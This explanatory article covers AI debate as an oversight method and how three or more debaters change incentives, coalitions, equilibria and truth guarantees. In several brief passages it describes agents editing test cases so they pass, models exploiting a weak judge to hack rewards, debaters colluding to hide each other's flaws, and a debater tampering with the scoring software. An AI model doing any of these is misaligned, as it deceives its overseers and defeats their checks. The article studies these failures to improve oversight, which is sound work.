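# AI debate with three or more debaters: incentives, coalitions and guarantees

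## How judged debate works and what adding a debater can mean

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two AI models, the debaters, answer a question and argue for their answers before a judge, who is a person or a weaker model. The judge picks a winner, and the verdict serves as a check on the answer or as the reward that trains the debaters. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the idea, and almost all of the theory since then has kept to two debaters with opposed rewards. The method allows more than two, but whether a third account helps the judge depends largely on what the added debater argues for and what earns it a reward.

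### The problem debate is meant to solve

Developers train language models partly on approval. The model produces an output, a person or another model rates it, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell good outputs from bad ones. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how well a person can do this. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. A person cannot perform others, such as a simulated robot's backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For still harder tasks, even a full explanation may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to find.

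Much of the work now given to AI agents falls in that last group. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes how a data analysis agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subpopulations and then build its report around the most surprising one. That breaks an unwritten rule, and an expert reading the report could easily miss it. Programming agents can cheat more crudely by editing the test cases so that they always pass. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for the general problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

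The difficulty remains when an AI judge does the rating. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as its only judge. The rewards rose while the share of correct answers fell, because the model had learned to exploit the judge's systematic errors. Debate is meant to make this kind of reward hacking harder by giving a debater a reason to point out the errors.

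### The two-debater game

In the game Irving and colleagues describe, two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, meaning the rewards always add up to zero, so whatever one debater wins the other loses.

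Their example is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped here would side with Bob. Alice replies that Bali is out because the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. It follows a single line of argument through a very large tree of possible ones, without listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches, prices and the weather in February. If both debaters are strong, the way that line ends is evidence about the whole tree. The format is rigid, however. If Alice answers the Bali suggestion with "Wait, no...Hawaii!", she loses, since Bali was a good enough objection to Alaska.

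Each debater in this game chooses which answer to defend, so none is required to lie, and two honest debaters may defend the same answer. Many experiments instead assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, which makes it easier to measure whether arguing for the truth is an advantage.

The debaters learn by self-play, the method behind the strongest Go programs. A model plays both roles against itself, and training reinforces whatever wins. Kenton and colleagues trained a single model this way to write solutions and criticise them, while the judge stayed fixed. After training, a user can take the model's opening answer without running a debate, on the theory that the model has learned to open with answers that withstand criticism.

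That theory rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim is true, a debater does best by telling the truth as convincingly as possible, because a capable opponent would expose anything else. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in some settings and fail in others. In their own small test, two programs, one honest and one not, argued over which handwritten digit an image showed. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the rest. Given six random pixels, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels and had to commit to their labels beforehand, the honest one won 88.9% of the time.

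Later evidence from natural-language debates is more mixed. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar technologies, with about half of them starting from a mistaken belief on the topic. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing a single expert argue for one answer did not improve it. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. So truth has an advantage with some judges, but we cannot assume it does with all of them.

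### Why short debates could settle large questions

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this model, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Alone, H can decide the problems in the class P. If one debater can give H a piece of evidence x to check, H can also decide problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If a second debater can then reply with y, H can settle statements of the form "there is an x such that for every y, H accepts", which go beyond NP. Irving and colleagues show that with polynomially many alternating turns and optimal play, such a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however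 long the computation takes. For example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, can debate how many primes lie below a very large number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, and subtraction gives the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers, this takes about n rounds.

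The result is an analogy for human judges and, as its authors say, leaves out a good deal. It assumes that H never errs and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It also assumes exactly two sides. The debater who wants a yes makes the choices for "there is" and the debater who wants a no makes those for "for every", so a third debater has no obvious place in the formula.

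### The debate game in symbols

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies when debate leads to true answers, using a definition of debate general enough to cover different rules. Its debate game begins with a world w, which represents all the facts that could matter and is drawn from a known distribution over possible worlds. Both debaters see w and a question q, and they simultaneously choose answers a<sub>1</sub> and a<sub>2</sub> from the permitted set A(q). They then take turns making arguments x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>, …, each within the rules of the debate, until the dialogue t = (q, a<sub>1</sub>, a<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, …) meets a stopping condition.

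The judge does not see w but can run one test e, which narrows down the worlds that are possible. In a dispute over two restaurants, the test might be a glance at the menus. The dialogue and the test result e(w) together fix the rewards:

u<sub>1</sub>(t, e(w)) lies between −1 and 1, and u<sub>2</sub>(t, e(w)) = −u<sub>1</sub>(t, e(w)).

The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome o, and a coin toss settles ties. Debate error, written τ(q, o, w), is the distance between that outcome and the truth. For a yes-or-no question, it can be 0 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one; for "How far is the Moon?" it could be the size of the mistake. The judge is not a player and receives no reward. The rules that turn a dialogue into rewards reflect the judge's habits and weaknesses.

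Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the debate error is zero whenever both debaters play optimally, and ε-truth-promoting if the error is then at most ε. The standard is strict because it must hold in every possible world and under every form of optimal play. They also derive error bounds for a simple special case in which each argument reveals one feature of the world.

### Equilibrium and the value of a game

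"Optimal play" here means a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each debater, where no debater can gain by changing only its own strategy. A game can have several equilibria with quite different rewards, which makes it hard to predict what training will produce. In a two-player zero-sum game, however, every equilibrium gives debater 1 the same expected reward, called the value of the game.

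To prove this, suppose that debater 1 receives v in an equilibrium with strategies (s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>) and v′ in another with strategies (t<sub>1</sub>, t<sub>2</sub>). Debater 1 cannot gain by switching from s<sub>1</sub> to t<sub>1</sub>, so the pair (t<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub>) gives debater 1 at most v. Debater 2 cannot gain by switching from t<sub>2</sub> to s<sub>2</sub>, and debater 1 loses only if debater 2 gains, so the same pair gives debater 1 at least v′. Hence v′ is at most v. Exchanging the two equilibria shows that v is at most v′, so v and v′ are equal. It also follows that a debater who plays an equilibrium strategy receives at least the value whatever the opponent does.

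Kovařík and Carey use this fact to split a debate into two phases. In the first, the debaters choose their answers. In the second, they argue, which is a zero-sum game whose value depends on the answers chosen. Each debater can work out that value in advance for any pair of answers, so choosing an answer amounts to picking a row or column in a table of values. For example, suppose that on a yes-or-no question the true answer earns its defender 0.6 against the false one when both sides play their best. If both debaters give the same answer and a coin toss decides who speaks first, neither has an advantage. The table shows debater 1's reward.

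| | Debater 2 gives the true answer | Debater 2 gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1 gives the true answer** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Debater 1 gives the false answer** | −0.6 | 0 |

The true answer is better for debater 1 in both columns and, by symmetry, for debater 2 in both rows. In the only equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth. The value of the game and the debate error are both 0.

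If the judge has a prejudice that good arguments cannot shift, so that the false answer earns 0.6 instead, both debaters give the false answer. The value is still 0, as it must be in any game that treats the two debaters alike, but the debate error is now 1. If neither answer has an edge, every payoff is 0, all four pairs of answers are equilibria, and the outcome can be true or false. A unique value therefore determines the debaters' rewards but not whether the outcome is true. The outcome is guaranteed to be true only if the true answer has the edge, which depends on the claim about lies and refutations.

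The uniqueness proof relies on the fact that if one of two debaters gains nothing from a move, the other loses nothing. This no longer holds with three debaters, even if the rewards still add up to zero, because a move that gains debater 2 nothing can transfer reward from debater 1 to debater 3.

### Four ways to add a debater

A third debater can mean at least four different things, and each changes the incentives in its own way.

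**A third debater can defend a third answer**, arguing for Hawaii from the start alongside the debaters for Alaska and Bali. A real question often has more than two plausible answers, and with only two debaters, nobody argues for the correct one if neither picks it. But the rule u<sub>2</sub> = −u<sub>1</sub> no longer determines each debater's reward. The designer has to decide how to divide Bali's loss between Alaska and Hawaii, and requiring the rewards to add up to zero does not settle that. An argument that defeats Bali now helps both of its rivals, so each has some reason to let the other make it, or to spare one rival and attack the other.

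An added debater can defend an answer that already has a defender. The debate still has two answers, but one or both sides have more advocates. *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) presents a system of this kind for deciding which of two chatbot replies is better. Three advocates write separate defences of each reply, the system merges them into one defence per side, and a panel of model jurors votes. On a standard set of conversations, the verdicts matched human preferences 85.1% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a single model judging alone. Most of that gain seems to come from the jury, since going from one juror to five added 8.8 points by itself.

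The paper also has a theorem that extra advocates widen the expected gap between the judge's scores for the two sides if the better reply tends to score higher. That condition looks too weak. Suppose the scores for both replies spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, with the better reply tending to score only slightly higher. If each side's score is that of its best advocate, as in the theorem, the expected gap shrinks from about 1/3 with one advocate per side to about 3/14 with three, because both sides' best scores tend to be closer to 1.

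Advocates in this system only follow a prompt. If training rewarded them, their behavior would depend heavily on whether advocates on the same side shared the reward. If they did, they would act as a team and might let a teammate's false statement stand. Competing for credit would instead give them a reason to correct each other, or to exaggerate more than each other.

In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, one player solves a problem and the other, a critic that offers no answer of its own, argues that the solution is wrong. If a fraction r of the judge's votes goes to the solver, the solver earns r and the critic earns 1 − r. These rewards add up to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the equilibria. Adding the critic reduced reward hacking. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic, and held up better as training went on. But the critic is rewarded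 whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques kept getting longer, and it won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for length. A 150-word cap restored the balance.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic agree or disagree with the solution, and both participants could win or lose. This makes the critic more like an inspector than an opponent. It helped the judge in three of five model pairings. In the other two, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Both of these papers have two participants. The critic's reward matters even more when it joins two debaters who defend rival answers, because a critic rewarded for every rejection has reason to attack both answers, including the true one.

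Irving and colleagues suggest replacing the two debaters with a fresh pair at every turn. The judge scores each pair separately, and the rewards within a pair add up to zero. A later debater then has no stake in defending a lie or an honest mistake by an earlier debater on the same side. But the judge has to decide whether a single statement in the middle of a debate was good, which can be much harder than naming the overall winner. An amateur can tell who won a game of Go without knowing which moves were mistakes. Finding an equilibrium also becomes harder. An algorithm can find one in polynomial time for a two-player zero-sum game written out as a table. With more than two players, the problem belongs to a class called PPAD, for which nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm when Irving and colleagues wrote. The same difficulty can arise whenever three or more debaters have separate rewards.

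### Judged debate and collaborative debate

A search for experiments with three or more debaters turns up a large literature on "multi-agent debate", but most of it studies collaboration rather than judged debate. In collaborative multi-agent debate, several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. A vote or a summarising model then combines the results. The models share a task and have no opposed rewards. The aim is a better answer from the group, whereas judged debate aims for a reliable verdict from a judge who is weaker than the debaters and whom they may try to mislead.

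*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies describing 151 multi-agent debate systems, and included only systems in which the models "collaboratively discuss to solve the same task". The group decides the answer in 52.3% of the systems and a judge does in 39.1%. Where the decision method is explicit, majority vote is the most common. Even the systems with a judge are mostly a poor guide to oversight. In about four fifths of all the systems, every agent in a debate runs on the same underlying model, so any judge is probably no weaker than the debaters.

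In a typical experiment, from *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), three, five or seven models speak in turn for up to five rounds. The numbers are odd so that a majority vote cannot end in a tie. *Debate or Vote* (2025) uses five models and compares debate with a plain vote on their first answers, without discussion. In one version of the debate, each model sees all the others' answers from the previous round. These experiments show whether pooling and discussion correct honest mistakes, but they show little about what a debater will do when it benefits from the judge's error.

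Motger and colleagues found no widely accepted definition of multi-agent debate, and the early papers already disagreed. Du and colleagues described models working towards a common answer, while Liang and colleagues described a "tit for tat" exchange under a judge. Elasky and colleagues nonetheless group both with discussion and majority voting, and treat debate before a judge as separate.

Few oversight experiments have used more than two debaters. Carro and colleagues review this work and cite only one paper on variants with multiple agents. Their own experiments use panels of three to seven judges, but only two debaters.

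## Payoffs and coalitions: why a zero-sum rule restrains two debaters but not three

There is little experimental evidence on how three rewarded debaters would behave, but game theorists have studied how a third player changes a contest since the 1940s. Two debaters with opposed rewards have nothing to gain from cooperating against the judge. With three debaters, two can gain at the third's expense, even if all three rewards still add up to zero.

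### Why two opposed debaters cannot gain together

Suppose both debaters have given false answers, and each knows the flaw in the other's. They could agree not to reveal these flaws. In a zero-sum debate u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> = 0, so the agreement can raise one debater's reward only by lowering the other's by the same amount. A debater who expects to lose by the agreement will not keep it.

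Repeating the debate does not help two debaters cooperate. Repeated play can sustain cooperation in many games, because a player who cheats faces retaliation later, but a series of zero-sum debates is itself a zero-sum game. Any favour lowers the giver's payoff by exactly as much as it raises the receiver's, so the two debaters cannot both gain by trading favours. Irving and colleagues conclude that repetition leaves optimal play unchanged, since a debater does at least as well by treating each debate separately.

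The argument applies only if the rewards follow the zero-sum rule. Irving and colleagues also consider a debater capable enough to break into the debate software and change the scoring so that both debaters always win, which would mean the game was no longer zero-sum. The opponent could win by reporting the attempt, but presumably only before it succeeded.

With three debaters, the rule becomes u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> + u<sub>3</sub> = 0, which is the same as u<sub>1</sub> + u<sub>2</sub> = −u<sub>3</sub>. Debaters 1 and 2 can now gain one unit each if debater 3 loses two.

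### The majority game

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern analysed such games in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory* (Forgó, 2004) sets out their approach. Each coalition S has a value v(S), the total reward its members can secure by acting together. In a constant-sum game, the value of a coalition plus the value of everyone outside it always equals v(N), the value of all the players together. In a zero-sum game, that total is zero. A game is essential if the players acting alone would secure less in total than v(N), so some of them can gain by joining forces.

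In a two-player constant-sum game, what the players can each secure alone adds up to the total, v({1}) + v({2}) = v(N), so they gain nothing by cooperating. With three players, two can gain by cooperating even when the total is fixed. The simplest example is the majority game. Three debaters answer a question, and one unit of reward goes to whichever two back the same answer, to divide as they like. A single debater can secure 0, any two can secure 1, and all three together can also secure 1. Subtracting 1/3 from each debater's reward makes the game zero-sum without changing anyone's incentives.

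No division of the unit is safe. If each debater is due to receive 1/3, debaters 1 and 2 can leave out debater 3 and take 1/2 each. Debater 3, who now has nothing, can offer debater 1 a share of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Debater 2 can then offer debater 3 half, and so on. Game theorists call the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on the core. To belong to it, a division (x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>, x<sub>3</sub>) would have to give every pair at least the 1 that the pair can secure:

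x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> ≥ 1, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> ≥ 1, x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> ≥ 1.

Adding these up gives 2(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>) ≥ 3, so the debaters would need at least 1.5 units. There is only one, so the core is empty.

The same thing happens in every essential constant-sum game. To satisfy the coalition of everyone except player i, a division must give that coalition at least v(N) − v({i}), which leaves player i with at most v({i}). If this holds for every player, the players together receive at most the sum of what each could secure alone. In an essential game, that sum is less than v(N), so part of the reward would go to no one.

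Because the core can be empty, von Neumann and Morgenstern proposed a different solution, the stable set. A set of divisions is stable if no coalition can enforce a switch between two of them that benefits all its members, but some coalition can enforce such a switch from any division outside the set to one inside it. In the majority game, the three even splits between two debaters form a stable set: (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). In one of the other stable sets, debater 3 never receives anything and the other two divide the unit in any proportion. Von Neumann and Morgenstern read each stable set as a standard of behaviour that a society might adopt, but did not say which one it would be.

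The theory predicts that two debaters will form a coalition, but not which two or which answer they will back. As described, the rewards do not depend on the truth, so two debaters who back a false answer earn as much as two who back the true one.

### Making any game zero-sum

With enough players, a zero-sum rule hardly restricts rewards. Von Neumann and Morgenstern turned other kinds of games into zero-sum games by adding an imaginary player who receives the negative of everyone else's total. This player makes no moves, so the strategic structure of the original game stays the same. *Any N-person Game Whether Zero-sum or Not* (2016) reproduces Anatol Rapoport's explanation of the device from *Fights, Games and Debates*.

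A badly designed debate might give Alice and Bob 1 each whenever the judge accepts both of their answers. Adding a passive player who loses 2 each time makes the rewards add up to zero, but Alice and Bob still have the same reason to cover for each other. A real third debater can end up in this passive role if it is too weak to sway the judge, and its losses can then offset whatever the other two gain. To find out whether a three-debater design resists collusion, its designer has to work out what each possible pair could gain by acting together.

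### Which coalitions hold together

A coalition that stands to gain may still fail if its members cannot bind themselves to their promises. Robert Aumann's strong Nash equilibrium (1959) ignores this and requires that no coalition can gain by any joint change of strategy. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, use the prisoner's dilemma to show why this requirement is too strict. Two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and leaves the other with −1. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is not a strong one, because both players would gain if they cooperated. But a promise to cooperate would not upset the equilibrium, since each player would gain by breaking the promise.

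Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, therefore consider only self-enforcing agreements. By their definition, a change of strategy by one player is always self-enforcing. A joint change by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it could then gain by a further self-enforcing change. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no coalition has a self-enforcing change that makes all its members better off.

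In the majority game, three debaters answer a yes-or-no question simultaneously, and those in the majority share the unit equally. This game has no coalition-proof equilibrium. It is an equilibrium for all three to give the true answer, or for all three to give the false one, since each gets 1/3 and a debater who switches alone gets 0. But from either, two debaters can switch together and get 1/2 each. Neither then gains by switching back, because it would still share the unit with one other debater. In the only other equilibrium, each debater tosses a coin and expects 1/3. Two debaters can do better by agreeing on an answer, since each then gets 1/3 if the third matches them and 1/2 if not, or 5/12 on average.

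Even a small advantage for the truth changes this. Suppose a majority for the true answer shares 1, while a majority for the false answer shares only 0.9. Two debaters who switch from unanimous truth to the false answer get 0.45 each, which still beats 1/3. But either of them could then rejoin the debater who stayed with the truth and get 0.5. The joint lie is profitable but not self-enforcing, so unanimous truth is coalition-proof.

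If the two debaters could bind themselves to an agreement to lie, they would gain by lying whenever a false majority shared a reward of more than 2/3. The truth would need a much larger advantage, because all three debaters know the true answer and share the reward for giving it, while two who coordinate in secret share the reward for the lie only with each other.

A coalition also gains from being unpredictable to outsiders. In Moreno and Wooders' main example, three players each choose heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 win a penny each and player 3 loses two. Otherwise player 3 wins two and the others lose one each. When everyone tosses a separate coin, players 1 and 2 lose half a penny each on average. If they both follow one coin toss that player 3 cannot see, they break even on average, and no coalition can improve on this arrangement.

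A shared coin is less reliable in the majority game, because either debater who shares it can gain by switching partners. The two who share it expect 5/12 each and the outsider expects 1/6. But if one of them told the outsider how the coin fell, that debater and the outsider could both give the opposite answer and collect 1/2 each.

Moreno and Wooders also prove that a combination of strategies is coalition-proof if it is the only one left after players repeatedly rule out strategies that are always worse than some alternative. A reward rule that made honesty strictly best for each debater, whatever the others did, would therefore withstand any coalition held together only by promises.

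Training could also hold a coalition together. If a developer updates one shared model on the combined reward of two debaters, neither has a separate reward, and the pair behaves like a single player. The two can then cooperate without promises, so the protection against coalitions that rely on promises no longer applies.

### Rewards that both debaters can earn

Training models to win arguments sounds like training them to deceive, but Irving and colleagues conclude that rewarding both debaters for honesty instead would probably make matters worse. The designer has no independent definition of honesty to reward, so the debaters could collude on statements that sound consistent but are false. Kovařík and Carey describe the incentive to collude as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me". In their examples, it arises when both debaters earn a reward because both answers seem good, or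 when both lose reward because the debate is inconclusive.

Suppose both debaters have given flawed answers. If only one exposes the other's flaw, it gains 0.8 and the other loses 0.8. If both do, or neither does, the zero-sum reward is 0 for each. Each debater therefore does better by exposing the other, whatever the other does. Now suppose each debater also gets a bonus of 1 when the judge finds no fault with either answer. A debater who expects the other to stay silent gets 1 by staying silent and only 0.8 by exposing the other, so mutual silence becomes an equilibrium. Mutual exposure is still an equilibrium too, but both debaters prefer mutual silence.

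*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that competition is the bigger problem. In its experiments, pairs of language models debated whether another model's response contained an error. Debaters told to win misread the task's requirements and made overconfident claims to mislead the judge. On four of the six pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better of the two models working alone, on a measure that penalises missed errors more than false alarms. A collaborative version, which prompted debaters to supply missing evidence and concede correct points, was the only form of debate that beat the better single model on average.

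In the theory, each collaborative debater earns a reward equal to the information its message adds about the true answer, beyond what the judge already has. That reward would remove the motive to mislead, but calculating it requires knowing the true answer, which the judge does not know. In the experiments, the prompts only asked for collaboration, so the results do not show what debaters would learn to do if they could earn more by colluding. One of the two debaters also served as the judge, so the experiments did not test a weaker judge supervising stronger models.

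Chen and colleagues prove that collaboration does at least as well as competition, but only by comparing the best equilibrium of collaborative debate with the worst equilibrium of competitive debate, in which the messages carry no information. That uninformative equilibrium does support their narrower conclusion that opposed rewards alone do not guarantee that a debate will inform the judge.

### A fresh pair at every step

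Irving and colleagues propose using a new pair of debaters at every step, so that later speakers don't have to defend earlier lies. The judge reads the statements of all the pairs before deciding the winner in each pair. Rewards are opposed only within a pair. If Alice<sub>n</sub>, who speaks at step n, receives w<sub>n</sub>, her opponent Bob<sub>n</sub> receives −w<sub>n</sub>.

The proposal includes ordinary debate as a special case, because giving every Alice the same score and every Bob the negative of that score reproduces any debate between two debaters. Irving and colleagues know of no natural way to reproduce the general version with only two debaters, so they think the general version may be the stronger model if the problems of judging and training can be solved.

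Debaters in different pairs can still make deals, even though the two members of each pair are opponents. Alice<sub>2</sub> and Alice<sub>7</sub> can both gain because their joint reward, w<sub>2</sub> + w<sub>7</sub>, is taken from two Bobs outside the coalition. The members of a coalition made up of complete pairs cannot all gain, since their total reward is always zero. Suppose Alice<sub>2</sub> has made a false claim. If Alice<sub>7</sub> backs it, the judge finds Alice<sub>7</sub>'s statement less useful and her score falls by 0.1, but Alice<sub>2</sub>'s score rises by 0.5, so together they gain 0.4. In return, Alice<sub>2</sub> could word her statement to make Alice<sub>7</sub>'s later task easier.

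In a single debate, this deal would probably fail. By the time Alice<sub>7</sub> speaks, Alice<sub>2</sub> has already done her part, so Alice<sub>7</sub> can keep the benefit and avoid the loss of 0.1. Alice<sub>2</sub> can foresee this, so she has no reason to help. The deal is much easier to sustain if the same debaters meet in many debates, because Alice<sub>7</sub> would lose future favours by breaking it. The argument that repetition changes nothing applies to two opposed debaters, and these two are not opposed. The deal could also hold if one model played every Alice and training rewarded their total score, or if Alice<sub>7</sub> lost nothing by backing the false claim.

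The judge could prevent such exchanges by settling each pair's score before the next pair speaks, so that later debaters could not help earlier ones. But the judge often needs a later statement to see that an earlier one was wrong.

### The difficulty of finding an equilibrium

Equilibria are also harder to find under the pairwise proposal, and the way to solve a two-player zero-sum game shows why. There, a player can look for the mix of options that guarantees the highest reward against any reply. Roughgarden (2018), in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, gives the standard method. Let A<sub>ij</sub> be the first player's reward when that player chooses option i and the opponent chooses option j. The first player seeks probabilities x<sub>i</sub> and the largest number v such that

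Σ<sub>i</sub> A<sub>ij</sub> x<sub>i</sub> ≥ v for every option j.

This is a linear program, which computers can solve in polynomial time. The opponent's problem is its dual and has the same optimal value. The two solutions together form an equilibrium.

The method depends on the two rewards being opposed. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) proved in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players whose rewards need not add up to zero. Every problem in PPAD has a solution, and the difficulty is finding it. A problem in PPAD is complete if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others.

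Even with only two debaters, a limited departure from zero-sum is enough to make equilibria hard to find. We can measure the departure by adding the two players' reward tables together and taking the rank of the result, which is its number of linearly independent rows. A zero-sum game gives a table of zeros, which has rank 0. *Constant Rank Bimatrix Games are PPAD-hard* (2014) shows that finding an equilibrium is already hard at rank 3. Adding the imaginary player to a hard two-player game produces a three-player zero-sum game that is just as hard.

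Giving every Alice the same score leaves only two opposed interests, but it does not remove the difficulty if teammates choose their strategies independently. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete with two players on each side. For a team against a single opponent, the problem is complete for CLS, a smaller class inside PPAD. The difficulty arises because teammates share a goal but cannot coordinate their random choices. If one model planned the moves of every Alice as a single strategy, the game would again have two players.

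Games made up of separate two-player contests are an exception. In these games, each player uses one strategy against all the others, and the rewards of all the players add up to zero. *Finding Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (2020) cites a proof by Cai and colleagues that linear programming can find an equilibrium in these games too. A debate about three holiday destinations could take this form if the judge compared each pair of destinations separately and added up each debater's margins. But the judge would have to ignore everything the Hawaii debater said when comparing Alaska and Bali. This format also wouldn't stop coalitions, because the debaters for Alaska and Bali could still argue less forcefully against each other and save their best arguments for use against Hawaii.

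These results are about the worst case, so they do not prove that training would fail on a particular debate. But Anagnostides and colleagues cite earlier work in which natural learning methods did fail to converge in games with two players on each side, and they see their hardness result as an explanation. The difficulty also depends on players choosing without seeing each other's moves. If debaters speak in turn and see everything said before, working backwards from the last move can in principle find an equilibrium for any number of debaters, but the enormous number of possible debates is then the obstacle.

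### Odd and even numbers of debaters

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, applies this method, known as backward induction, to a simple debate with any number of debaters. The n debaters all know the true answer and state their answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones. If they all give the same answer, the judge must accept it. Otherwise, they argue for T rounds, each giving one piece of evidence for its own answer per round. The judge then chooses the best-supported answer and picks one of its backers at random.

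A debater receives 1 if the judge picks it, plus a small amount ε if the judge's answer is true. If ε is negative, the debater is slightly hostile and would rather the judge were wrong. If k debaters back the winning answer, each has a 1/k chance of being picked, so they share one unit of reward in expectation.

The judge starts with a score for each answer, based on how likely it seemed beforehand. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of a false answer and 1 + λ to the score of the true one, so a positive λ means the truth is slightly easier to support. The judge doesn't adjust for the fact that debaters select their evidence. If a debaters back the true answer, b back the false one, and each presents T pieces of evidence, the two scores rise by aT(1 + λ) and bT. Sornwanee assumes that |λ| is less than 1/n, where n is the number of debaters, and that the debate is long enough to outweigh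 the judge's initial belief. The side with more debaters then always wins, and λ matters only when the sides are equal.

The theorems cover questions with two possible answers and require |ε| < 1/n<sup>2</sup>. The first theorem assumes that the truth is slightly easier to support (λ > 0) and that the debaters are slightly hostile (ε < 0). When two debaters disagree, they tie, and the truth wins the tie. The table shows what the second debater receives.

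| First debater's answer | Second debater gives the true answer | Second debater gives the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **True** | 1/2 + ε | ε |
| **False** | 1 + ε | 1/2 |

The true answer is better in both rows, so the second debater always gives it. Knowing this, the first debater expects 1/2 + ε from the true answer and only ε from the false one, so both tell the truth despite their slight hostility.

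With three debaters, there are no ties, and we can start with the last debater's choice. If the first two agree, the third joins them, because it would get no share of the reward by dissenting. If the first two disagree, the third decides the majority and has a 1/2 chance of being picked whichever side it joins, so its slight hostility leads it to choose the false answer.

The second debater does better by giving the false answer, whatever the first has said. If the first has told the truth, agreeing leads to a unanimous answer and a payoff of 1/3 + ε, while giving the false answer brings the third debater to its side and yields 1/2. If the first has given the false answer, agreeing yields 1/3, while telling the truth leaves the second debater alone on the losing side. The first debater can foresee that the other two will give the false answer whatever it says. It gets nothing by telling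 the truth and 1/3 by joining them, so all three give the false answer.

The same reasoning works for larger numbers. A debater who could secure an early majority for one answer may prefer not to, because everyone who speaks later would join that side and reduce that debater's share. The outcome therefore depends on what happens when the debaters are evenly divided. With an even number of debaters, the final vote can be a tie, and λ determines the outcome. With an odd number, the last debater may face an even split among the others, and then ε does. Sornwanee's second theorem reverses both signs, making the truth slightly harder to support and the debaters slightly friendly. An odd number then gives unanimous truth and an even number gives unanimous falsehood. The same proof covers the two remaining combinations of signs.

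| | Even number of debaters | Odd number of debaters |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth easier to support, hostile debaters** | True | False |
| **Truth harder to support, friendly debaters** | False | True |
| **Truth easier to support, friendly debaters** | True | True |
| **Truth harder to support, hostile debaters** | False | False |

Sornwanee concludes that the right number of debaters depends on the debaters and on the question. This would be hard to act on because a designer would need to know the signs of two quantities that may be tiny, and Sornwanee notes that both could vary with the true answer. If ε is exactly zero, the last of three debaters is indifferent in a split, and either outcome is possible.

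The results also depend on the debaters answering in turn. If two debaters answer simultaneously, the table still applies and both tell the truth. If three do, the game becomes almost exactly the majority game with equal shares. Unanimous truth and unanimous falsehood are both equilibria, and in either one, two debaters can gain by switching together.

With four debaters answering simultaneously, and the signs of the first theorem, coalitions can help the judge. Unanimous falsehood is an equilibrium that gives each debater 1/4. But if two debaters switch to the truth, they create a tie, win it, and get 1/2 + ε each. Unanimous truth is harder for a coalition to break. Three debaters who switch to the falsehood would get 1/3 each, but any one of them could do better by switching back, which would create a tie that the truth wins.

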